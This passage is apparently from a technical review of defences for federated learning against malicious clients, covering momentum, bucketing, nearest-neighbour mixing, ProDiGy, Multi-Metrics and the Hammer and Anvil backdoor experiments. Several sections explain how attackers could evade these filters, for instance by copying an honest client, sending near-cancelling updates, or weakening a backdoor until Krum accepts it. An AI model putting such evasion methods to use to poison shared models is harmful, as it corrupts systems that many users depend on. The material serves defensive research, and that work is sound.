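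The steps must be small too, because old gradients were computed on older versions of the model. The proof sets 1 − β in proportion to the step size, so stronger momentum goes with smaller steps.

Momentum doesn't help with differences between clients. If a client has only pictures of cats, all its gradients reflect cats, and so does their average. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proved that the expected mean squared distance of honest momentum vectors from their average is at most

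3·[(1 − β)/(1 + β)]·[1 + 1/(n − f)]·dσ² + 3ζ².

Raising β towards 1 removes the first term but leaves the second.

Experiments on non-IID data have given uneven results. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) tested several methods on MNIST. A baseline with ordinary momentum lost accuracy sharply under sign flipping at the higher of two attack levels. The paper's own method, which uses the Nesterov variant of momentum, came first or second in every setting.

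Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result v, shortens each client's difference from v to length τ if it is longer, and adds the average of these differences to v. It rejects no clients, but each of the n clients can move the result by at most τ/n in one clipping step. This rule did best in almost all their CIFAR-10 tests.

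However, each distant attacker still pulls the result by the full τ/n. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the resulting error grows with both the share of malicious clients and the differences between clients. Its alternative gives no weight to updates further than τ away.

### Bucketing

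In a second paper, Karimireddy and colleagues address the differences between clients' data. The server shuffles the n updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and applies Krum or another rule to the averages. If a bucket combines a client that has images of cats with one that has images of ships, its average reflects both.

Bucketing averages client updates in random groups of s. This provably divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by s, including the part caused by differences in the clients' data. But one malicious client corrupts the average of its whole bucket, so the malicious share can become up to s times larger.

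This rules out bucketing in the running example. Buckets of two would leave the server with five vectors, and in two thirds of rounds the three attackers would be in three different buckets, so they would influence a majority of the vectors. For a worst-case guarantee, s can be at most n/(2f), which is 1.67 here, so the server has to leave the updates unmixed. The proof for Krum is stricter and allows buckets of two only if fewer than an eighth of clients are malicious.

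The reduction in distance also holds only on average over random shuffles. Allouah and colleagues point out that an unlucky shuffle can put similar clients together, which leaves the buckets as far apart as the original updates. Attackers can do the most damage in those rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the honest clients. The malicious clients all copied the same honest client. The table shows percentage accuracy.

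| Rule | No buckets | Buckets of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Centred clipping | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helped Krum even though its guarantee doesn't cover this many attackers. Plain averaging still did best, because the attackers sent only genuine updates and averaging used every client's update.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

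Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the update itself:

yᵢ = (Vᵢ:₁ + Vᵢ:₂ + … + Vᵢ:ₙ₋f) / (n − f)

where Vᵢ:ⱼ is the j-th closest update to Vᵢ. The server then applies Krum or another rule to the n mixed updates.

In the running example, each mixed update averages seven of the ten originals. If the three attackers are far away, the seven updates nearest to any honest client's update are the seven honest ones. All seven honest clients then have the same mixed update, the honest mean. Krum gives it a score of zero and selects it. On IID data, this mean is about 0.38 from g, compared with 1 for a single honest update.

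The table shows how each method changes the two parts of the expected squared distance between honest vectors in the running example, with ζ = 1.

| Method | From sampling noise | From different data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Buckets of two, both honest | 1 | 1 |
| Mixing, with distant attackers | 0 | 0 |

Mixing works less well against nearby attackers. Identical malicious updates at an offset Δ are closer to an honest client than its honest peers are, on average, when

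Δ² < dσ² + ζ².

All three attackers then enter every honest client's group of seven and make up 43% of each mixed update. This is better than Krum alone, which could select a malicious update outright, but worse than plain averaging, where they make up 30%. On IID data, attackers who shift their updates by just under one spread of the honest updates would leave a bias of about 0.43 spreads in every round.

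The guarantee for mixing makes no assumption about how the data is distributed. The server only has to know f, which must be less than n/2. Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, the same rule after mixing has a coefficient of at most

[8f/(n − f)]·(κ + 1).

With one attacker among 100 clients, their bound for Krum falls from 6.1 to 0.57, but with three among ten it rises from 10.5 to 39. Wang and colleagues state that the bound improves only when f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ), a threshold that is always below one ninth. Mixing can still help in practice when the bound gets worse, so this condition does not establish their conclusion that mixing helps only against a small share of attackers.

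It did so in the MNIST tests by Allouah and colleagues, where four of 17 clients were malicious. They split the data among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, a common way to give each client a very uneven mix of classes. Every honest client used momentum with β = 0.9. The table shows the highest accuracy (%) reached during 800 rounds. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

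| Attack | Krum | Bucketing and Krum | Mixing and Krum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Little Is Enough | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| Reversed mean | 10.3 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Label flipping | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Sign flipping | 51.2 | 47.5 | 82.4 |
| Copying one client | 86.8 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

Krum did badly with momentum alone, which is consistent with the remaining 3ζ². Mixing did not improve every rule. The geometric median, which finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, reached 92.0% under *A Little Is Enough* by itself and 81.3% after mixing.

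### An error that no rule can remove

Some of the damage is unavoidable when clients have different data. Allouah and colleagues give an example in which seven clients send updates that move the model toward 0 and three send updates that move it toward another point z. If the three are malicious, the right answer is 0. If instead three of the seven are malicious, the honest clients are the other four and the three at z, so the right answer is 3z/7. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it cannot tell which answer is right.

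The server's choice is always at least 3‖z‖/14 from one of the two answers. If ζ = 1 in the second case, z has length 2.02, and the honest clients can be left with a gradient of length at least 0.43, even with more rounds or larger batches.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n)·ζ². Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing reaches this order when clients compute exact gradients, and does so on average when they use random batches and momentum. Experiments in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) follow the same pattern, with training stopping short of the lowest possible loss and the remaining error rising with both the share of attackers and the differences between clients.

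Models large enough to fit every client's data at once are an exception. Their honest gradients all shrink to zero at the same point, so the honest clients agree more as training continues. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the gradient can reach zero in this case, provided that the differences between clients shrink in proportion to the gradient and are small enough relative to the share of malicious clients.

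### ProDiGy's two scores

*ProDiGy* adds a second test to the usual preference for updates that are close to each other. Like FoolsGold, it treats overly uniform updates as a possible sign of collusion, but it checks for uniformity only among a client's nearest neighbours.

For each client k, the server sorts the other clients by distance. Let δₖ,ᵢ be the squared distance to the i-th nearest one. The proximity score is

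sₚ(k) = 1 / (δₖ,f + δₖ,f₊₁ + … + δₖ,ₙ₋f₋₁).

This sum leaves out the nearest f − 1 clients and the furthest f. An attacker has at most f − 1 accomplices, so leaving out the nearest f − 1 stops attackers who send identical updates from raising one another's scores. Leaving out the furthest f stops distant attackers from lowering the scores of honest clients. With ten clients and three attackers, the sum covers the third to sixth nearest.

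The dissimilarity score uses the client and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, a group of f updates:

s_d(k) = (standard deviation of the group) / (length of the group's mean).

The standard deviation is the square root of the mean squared distance from the group's mean, so it is zero when the updates are identical. The server multiplies the two scores, sets the f lowest products to zero, and averages the remaining updates, weighted by their products. Using many clients instead of one is meant to represent the variety in their data.

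### One round with three identical attackers

Suppose the gradient in the running example has length 1, the data is IID, and three attackers send the honest mean shifted by 0.5 at right angles to the gradient. The squared distance between two honest updates is 2, but the squared distance from a malicious update to an honest one is only 1.25, so Krum would select a malicious update.

| | Attacker | Honest client |
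| --- | --- | --- |
| Third to sixth nearest, squared distances | 1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 | 1.25, 2, 2, 2 |
| Proximity score | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Dissimilarity score | 0 | 0.48 |
| Product | 0 | 0.066 |

The attackers still score higher on proximity than the honest clients, even when their closeness to each other isn't counted, because their updates are more central. The dissimilarity score removes them, and ProDiGy then averages the seven honest updates with nearly equal weights.

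The attackers could add independent noise so that their updates are no longer identical. If they add as much noise as the honest updates contain, their product rises to 0.072, but the honest clients' rises to 0.088, so ProDiGy still rejects the attackers.

### Results on CIFAR-10

*ProDiGy* compared the rule with several others, each combined with mixing. The table shows final accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, after 2,000 rounds with one local step and no momentum. The non-IID data again used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. All the attackers reversed the honest mean, which the "near" ones then shortened to a tenth or less and the "distant" ones multiplied by 10 to 100. They tried several strengths and used the one that moved the server's result furthest from the honest mean.

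| Data and rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Near reversed | Distant reversed | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IID, averaging | 78.3 | 10.1 | 75.1 | 10.0 | 73.6 | 66.7 |
| IID, mixing and Krum | 78.3 | 10.0 | 72.2 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 72.3 |
| IID, mixing and clipping | 78.4 | 10.0 | 72.4 | 10.0 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| IID, ProDiGy | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 67.8 |
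| Non-IID, averaging | 59.3 | 10.0 | 54.1 | 10.0 | 44.6 | 10.0 |
| Non-IID, mixing and Krum | 59.6 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 57.3 | 39.0 | 54.2 |
| Non-IID, mixing and clipping | 60.3 | 12.3 | 48.9 | 10.0 | 45.9 | 50.6 |
| Non-IID, ProDiGy | 58.4 | 55.9 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 52.7 |

Under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, the accuracy of mixing and Krum fell to 10.0%, the level of random guessing, on both IID and non-IID data. ProDiGy kept 77.4% on IID data and 55.9% on non-IID data, within three percentage points of its accuracy without an attack.

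The distant reversed updates were at least a hundred times longer than the near ones, but they hardly affected Krum after mixing, because an update that far away is never among an honest client's seven nearest. Mixing worked equally well with the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

Centred clipping was the exception. It used a fixed clipping threshold τ of 10, so three attackers among ten clients could together move the result by 3 in each clipping step, probably more than the length of the honest gradient. Wang and colleagues also saw centred clipping fail against large malicious updates, especially when clients' data differed greatly.

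On non-IID data, the near reversed updates reduced accuracy to 16.6% with mixing and Krum, compared with 54.1% with plain averaging. These updates are close to zero, so the honest updates nearest to them tend to be the shortest ones. Krum may have kept choosing a mixture of those short updates and the attackers' updates, which would leave the other clients' data with little influence.

### What momentum and local steps add

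*ProDiGy* also tested momentum with β = 0.9 and ten local steps per round. Ten steps make the shared part of an update about ten times longer but the noise only about three times longer. The table shows accuracy under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*.

| Data and rule | One step | One step, momentum | Ten steps | Ten steps, momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IID, averaging | 10.1 | 45.9 | 50.8 | 78.6 |
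| IID, mixing and Krum | 10.0 | 48.5 | 54.3 | 79.9 |
| IID, ProDiGy | 77.4 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| Non-IID, averaging | 10.0 | 10.2 | 14.5 | 23.6 |
| Non-IID, mixing and Krum | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Non-IID, ProDiGy | 55.9 | 50.2 | 66.1 | 57.2 |

On IID data, momentum and ten local steps together raised the accuracy of mixing with Krum from 10.0% to 79.9%. On non-IID data, the same changes raised it only to 18.8%. This fits the condition for attackers to enter the mixtures, Δ² < dσ² + ζ². Momentum reduces the noise term dσ², which is the only term on the right-hand side when data is IID. It doesn't reduce ζ², the term for differences between clients' data, so attackers can still enter the mixtures when data is non-IID.

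Plain averaging improved almost as much as mixing and Krum on IID data and did slightly better on non-IID data. So most of the protection against this attack came from reducing the noise, and the filter added little.

ProDiGy's advantage was similar on FEMNIST, where clients differ mainly in handwriting. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, it reached 87.5% under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, while mixing and Krum scored 4.0%.

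### Sign flipping

ProDiGy is weakest against sign flipping. The next table shows accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and ten local steps, averaged over three runs.

| Malicious clients | A Little Is Enough: mixing and Krum | A Little Is Enough: ProDiGy | Sign flipping: mixing and Krum | Sign flipping: ProDiGy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50.1 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 68.5 | 54.4 | 46.5 |
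| 6 | 13.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 36.9 |

Under sign flipping, ProDiGy was less accurate than mixing and Krum each time, although with four or six attackers the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. For each number of attackers, ProDiGy's worst result was still better than the worst result for mixing and Krum.

To explain why sign flipping works, *ProDiGy* measured the distances between all ten clients' updates in round 100 of a non-IID run. One honest client's update was closer to a malicious client's update than to another honest client's. The rule's first score depends on these distances, so it can't reliably separate honest clients from malicious ones in such cases.

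This can happen because reversing an update doesn't always make it less like the others. A client whose examples are all cats pushes the model to predict "cat" more often and "dog" less often. A client whose examples are all dogs does the opposite, so if it is malicious and reverses its update, the result resembles the cat client's update.

The dissimilarity score may make this worse. If a group contains updates that point in opposite directions, its mean is short and its score is high. ProDiGy would then give an attacker a higher score when its honest neighbours' updates point in the opposite direction to its own.

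When clients used momentum, plain averaging was the best defence against sign flipping on non-IID data. In the ten-client test with ten local steps, it reached 64.0% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for ProDiGy and 39.6% for mixing combined with Krum. *ProDiGy* explains that averaging favours no direction, while a filter can mistake malicious updates for honest ones. If all ten clients compute similar updates and three reverse theirs, the average still keeps about 40% of the gradient.

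### Limits of the rule

ProDiGy needs a value for f, which sets how many neighbours it leaves out, how large a group it tests for uniformity, and how many clients it discards. *ProDiGy* reports the best performance when the server's estimate of f is accurate, and leaves a method for estimating it to future work. The formula also fails at f = 1, because the group then contains only the client itself. Every client therefore has a dissimilarity score of zero, and the server has nothing to average.

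Overestimating f weakens the guarantee of any rule, not only Krum. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that a rule built to withstand f̂ attackers has a robustness coefficient of at least f̂/(n − f − f̂) when there are actually f attackers. With ten clients, a rule built for three attackers therefore has a coefficient of at least 0.43 even if every client is honest. If the server underestimates f, some rules with a good guarantee for f̂ attackers can have an unlimited error.

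The ProDiGy rule has no proof of robustness, and the paper *ProDiGy* leaves the best attacks against it to future work. The rule's formulas suggest that attackers could copy an honest client, which would also work against FoolsGold. If three attackers did this, the honest client's two nearest neighbours would be identical to it, so its dissimilarity score would be zero and the server would discard it along with the copies.

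Attackers could also exploit the division by the length of the group's mean. Suppose the gradient in the running example has length 1 and three attackers send different vectors of length 0.5 that nearly cancel, leaving a mean of length 0.02. Each attacker then has a dissimilarity score of 0.5/0.02 = 25 and a product of about 2.8, compared with 0.088 for an honest client. ProDiGy would discard three honest clients and give the other four a combined 4% of the total weight, so training would almost stop.

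## Attackers who know the filter: the Hammer and Anvil experiments

Attackers can exploit a rule's formulas only if they know which rule the server uses. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who know the rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before they send their own. These attackers plant backdoors, while most crafted attacks, such as Min-Max, only lower accuracy.

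The first version of the paper tested Krum and two simpler rules: norm-bounding, which clips long updates, and median-of-means, which combines bucketing with the coordinate-wise median. The current version, retitled *Toward a Theory of Backdoors in Federated Learning*, adds FLAME and Multi-Metrics, two defences designed against backdoors.

### Deviation, and what a filter has to accept

Fenaux and colleagues describe an attack by its deviation δ, the distance between the expected average of the honest updates and the expected average of the malicious ones. In the noise model, this is the offset Δ. They argue that filters work better when δ is larger, so each filter should have a threshold δ₁ above which it stops the backdoor. They also argue that fine-tuning (training the finished model further on clean data) works better when δ is smaller, so it should have a threshold δ₂ below which it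 removes the backdoor. If a server uses both, attackers can succeed only with a deviation between δ₂ and δ₁, and closing this gap makes the server safe.

The current version adds that any filter that lets the model learn must accept some sufficiently small deviation. Fenaux and colleagues argue for all these propositions without formal proofs.

Under the noise model, we can prove a limited form of the claim about filters. Suppose an attacker computes a genuine update and adds a fixed vector of length δ. If the noise is Gaussian, the filter's chance of accepting this update differs from its chance of accepting the genuine one by at most

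2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. In the running example, with σ = 0.01, this is about 20 percentage points at δ = 0.005. A filter that accepts an honest client 90% of the time must therefore accept this attacker at least 70% of the time.

However, 0.005 is only half a per cent of the honest spread. At a deviation of one honest spread, the bound allows any difference, so whether the filter accepts the update depends on its particular rule. The bound also weakens if the server uses records from earlier rounds. When the same client repeats the 0.005 shift for 100 rounds, the possible difference grows from 20 to 99 percentage points.

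A small δ doesn't guarantee that malicious updates pass the filter either. The proof relies on the attacker's update containing the same noise as an honest one, but δ measures only the difference between averages. Three identical updates at the honest mean have a δ of zero, yet ProDiGy rejects them for being too uniform.

A small deviation that a filter has to accept does harm only if it is large enough for a backdoor. The propositions don't establish how large that is, so the case against existing filters depends on experiments.

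### Trading strength for closeness

Attackers who know the filter can work out in advance whether it would accept an update. They weaken the attack until it passes, keeping as much of the backdoor as the filter allows. This works against distance filters because the update is close enough to the honest ones, and against clustering filters because the filter groups it with them.

Krum leaves attackers a lot of room. Under the noise model with 20 clients, it selects a lone attacker's update up to one honest spread from the honest mean. If eight attackers send identical updates, that limit rises to 2.4 spreads. An attacker who knows the honest mean can leave out the noise that honest updates contain and use the whole distance for the backdoor.

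In one test, Krum selected a lone attacker's update in every round. The model trained more steadily and was more accurate on ordinary images than it was without an attack, because the malicious update included part of the honest clients' average update. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

This result doesn't contradict Krum's guarantee, which covers progress on the main task. A model can make that progress and still learn a backdoor.

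### Multi-Metrics

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, designed Multi-Metrics on the principle that an attack that evades one measure of similarity may still stand out on another. In each round, the server

1. computes the Euclidean length of each update, its Manhattan length (the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates), and the cosine similarity between the client's model and the global model;
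2. adds up the differences between each client and all the others, separately for each measure;
3. combines the three totals into one score, allowing for their different scales and the correlations between them;
4. keeps a fixed share of clients with the lowest scores and averages their updates, weighted by the amount of data.

The best share in their tests was 30%.

Huang and colleagues include Manhattan distance because Euclidean distances become nearly equal when there are many parameters. They prove that the gap between the nearest and furthest points is larger for Manhattan distance by a factor of about √d. But Manhattan distances are also larger by about the same factor, so the relative gap hardly changes. In the running example, the standard deviation of the length of an honest client's noise is 0.7% of the mean for Euclidean distance and 0.8% for Manhattan distance.

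Manhattan length is more useful when combined with Euclidean length. If two updates have the same Euclidean length, the one that spreads its changes over more parameters has the greater Manhattan length. The server can therefore detect an unusual pattern of changes even when the Euclidean length is normal.

Combining the three measures, as Multi-Metrics does, worked well in the hardest test, in which attackers trained on rare images and kept their models within a fixed distance of the global model. The test used CIFAR-10 and 200 clients with non-IID data. The server picked ten clients per round, and one attacker took part in every tenth round. With only one measure, the backdoor succeeded 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the measure. With all three, it succeeded 3.1% of the time. The rate was 59.2% with Krum and 5.1% with FLAME, which was also about five percentage points less accurate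 than Multi-Metrics on ordinary images.

Huang and colleagues assume that attackers know the server's rule, but they tested four existing attacks that were not designed against Multi-Metrics. The filter is a fairly easy target for an attacker who uses that knowledge, because it reduces each update to three numbers. For example, an update and its exact reverse have the same Euclidean and Manhattan lengths.

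### Results with 20 clients

Fenaux and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 20 clients, all of which took part in every round. One, two, four or eight of the clients were malicious. The attackers wanted the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contained their trigger, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the model did so for more than half of such images.

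One attacker was enough to defeat Krum, with a success rate of 97%. Two attackers reached 56% against FLAME, just above the threshold, and eight reached 98%. Four attackers reached 99% against Multi-Metrics. In the first version's tests, one attacker reached 90% against norm-bounding. Median-of-means limited a single attacker to 6%, but two attackers reached almost 100%.

Krum probably did worst because it uses only one update, so if that update contains a backdoor, no other updates dilute it. FLAME and Multi-Metrics average several updates. If Multi-Metrics keeps 30% of 20 clients, it averages six updates. One attacker who passes the filter contributes a sixth of that average, and four who pass contribute two thirds.

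Multi-Metrics did well in its own tests and probably failed here because the attackers used their knowledge of its rule. The number of attackers doesn't explain the failure. In one of the earlier tests, four of the ten clients in every round were malicious, compared with four of 20 here, and the backdoor succeeded only 10% of the time. However, the two studies also used different attacks and data splits, which could account for some of the difference.

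The current version of the paper analyses six other defences without testing them: FoolsGold combined with Krum, Fine-tune & Prune, MARS, MASA, BART-FL and AlignIns. Its conclusions about them depend on the unproved propositions. This matters particularly for FoolsGold because it penalises clients for being too similar to one another, and δ does not measure that similarity.

### Adding clipped fine-tuning

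Fenaux and colleagues propose a two-stage defense. A filter such as Krum limits large deviations during training, and the server then fine-tunes the finished model on a small clean dataset to remove any backdoor that passed the filter.

Hammer and Anvil adapted a method called super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. Without changes, the method ruined the federated model's accuracy and left the backdoor in place. Limiting the length of each gradient solved this problem in easy cases, but fine-tuning alone still failed against most of the paper's attacks.

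The table shows the first version's backdoor success rates, in per cent, after clipped fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, averaged over three runs. The trigger was a small pattern added to the image. Before fine-tuning, every rate was at least 90%, except for median-of-means with one attacker.

| Malicious clients | Krum | Norm-bounding | Median-of-means | Averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
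| 1 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 4.8 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 40.3 | 84.7 | 93.7 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 67.9 | 96.7 | 91.5 |
| 8 | 36.3 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 98.7 |

Only the combination with Krum kept the attack's success rate below the 50% threshold every time. With a second trigger, a pattern blended into the image, it kept the rate at or below 10%. But 50% is a generous threshold. With eight attackers and the first trigger, the model still gave the attackers' answer for more than a third of triggered images, compared with less than 6% in tests where it did not learn the backdoor.

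Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the Krum models by 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points in seven of the eight settings and raised it by 7 points in the other. Krum also reduces accuracy, so the full defence lowers it by more than fine-tuning alone. The final models reached 70% to 76% on ordinary images, while plain averaging reached 82% to 85% before fine-tuning.

The server also needs clean data, which it may not have. The 2,000 clean images were 4% of the training set, almost as many as the 2,400 that each client held. With 500 images, fine-tuning still kept the backdoor's success rate below 27% under Krum, but accuracy fell to between 57% and 64%. Increasing the clean set from 2,000 to 5,000 images raised accuracy by only 2.3 points.

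A server can't measure the backdoor's success rate because it doesn't know the trigger, but it can stop training when accuracy levels off. With 2,000 images, accuracy and backdoor success both settled after about 20 passes through the clean data.

On MNIST, the combined defence reduced backdoor success to between 9% and 24% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Fenaux and colleagues also trained a model on the server's 2,400 clean images alone. That model reached 94.7% accuracy, about three points below the defended federated models, so the clients' data improved accuracy fairly little in that test.

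The experiments on non-IID data split CIFAR-10 using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The attack on Krum succeeded at least 96.8% of the time before fine-tuning and less than half the time afterwards, whatever the number of attackers. Final accuracy was between 72.6% and 74.3%. The tests of mixing and ProDiGy used a parameter of 0.1, which makes clients' data differ more, and the defence might do worse on such a split.

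### Whether small deviations are easy to remove

The combined defence relies on fine-tuning working better when δ is smaller, and the Krum results fit this. Under the noise model, increasing the number of attackers from one to eight raises the largest offset that Krum accepts from 1.0 to 2.4 honest spreads, and the attack's success rate after fine-tuning rises from 12% to 36%.

The norm-bounding results fit less well. The success rate after fine-tuning rose from 17% with one attacker to 84% with eight, although δ should hardly change because the limit on the length of each attacker's update stays the same. The success rate probably rose because δ describes the updates in one round, while fine-tuning has to undo everything the attackers have added to the model. Eight attackers make up a larger share of the average in every round, so they can plant a stronger backdoor with the same δ.

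Outside federated learning, Min, Qin and colleagues found that backdoors can be harder to remove when fewer training images are poisoned (*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, 2023). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors when at least 10% of the images were poisoned, but it generally failed at 5% or less. With 1% poisoned, a simple pattern still triggered the backdoor 99.8% of the time after fine-tuning.

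Min and colleagues' explanation is that, with few poisoned examples, the network's internal representations of triggered and clean images overlap, so small adjustments don't separate them. The result is a reason not to assume that a weaker attack leaves a backdoor that is easier to remove, but it doesn't directly test the claim about δ. A small share of poisoned data need not produce a small change in the model, and clipped fine-tuning is more aggressive than ordinary fine-tuning.

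Model replacement, an older attack that Fenaux and colleagues tested, appears to be an exception to the claim about filters. They class its updates as large, so Krum should reject them easily, but the attack reached 100% success before fine-tuning. Accuracy on ordinary images was 10%, so the model may have given the attackers' answer to every image. Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success to 14% and restored accuracy to 73%.

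Fenaux and colleagues argue that their attacks are adapted to both stages of the defence because they use the largest deviation that passes the filter, which should be the hardest for fine-tuning to remove. This holds only if a larger deviation is always harder to remove. They also tested Forget-Me-Not, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, with eight attackers and no filter. Clipped fine-tuning reduced its success from 95.5% to 35.7%. An attack designed both to pass Krum and to survive fine-tuning would be a stricter test.

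### How much depends on the attackers' knowledge

Testing a filter against attackers who know everything is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses. Krum's designers had such attackers in mind, since its guarantee allows malicious updates to depend on the honest ones. One successful attack is enough to show that a filter can fail, but the combined defence could still be unsafe even if it has survived the attacks tested so far.

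The assumption is less realistic for deployed systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider access to every client's data impractical in production. They estimate that attackers who manipulate updates directly could control at most 0.01% of the clients in a large system of phones. One attacker among 20 clients is 500 times that share. At 0.01%, a system that picked 20 phones at random each round would include an attacker in only about one round in 500. In a federation of 20 banks, a single malicious bank would be enough to match the one-in-20 share, although the researchers think contracts and professional maintenance make this unlikely too. Their analysis covers untargeted attacks, so it does not show how much harm a rare backdoor attacker could do.

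A lone attacker's result against Krum probably depends most on whether it can see the other clients' updates. Under the noise model, a single client's estimate of the honest mean is off by a full honest spread. Krum allows no more than that, which leaves no room for the backdoor unless the attacker has more data than the other clients. Eight attackers who pool their updates are off by only about 0.35 honest spreads and have a limit of 2.4, so they lose much less by not seeing the other updates.

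Older backdoor attacks, which use no knowledge of the honest updates, support this. Of those that Fenaux and colleagues tried against Krum, all except model replacement succeeded at most 4.2% of the time. These attacks were also not adapted to Krum, so the difference from 97% reflects both the attacker's knowledge and the attack's design.

Fenaux and colleagues note that their attacks on norm-bounding and median-of-means require knowing the rule but not the honest updates. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier backdoor attack, usually run by a single client, that balances the backdoor against closeness without access to other clients' updates.

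*Hammer and Anvil* does not show how well a backdoor attacker would do with only its own data and the global models it receives. *XFED* reports that attackers with just this information got past eight defences on six datasets. This shows that attackers can sometimes pass a filter without full knowledge, but the attacks were untargeted, so they do not show that a backdoor would survive under the same limits.
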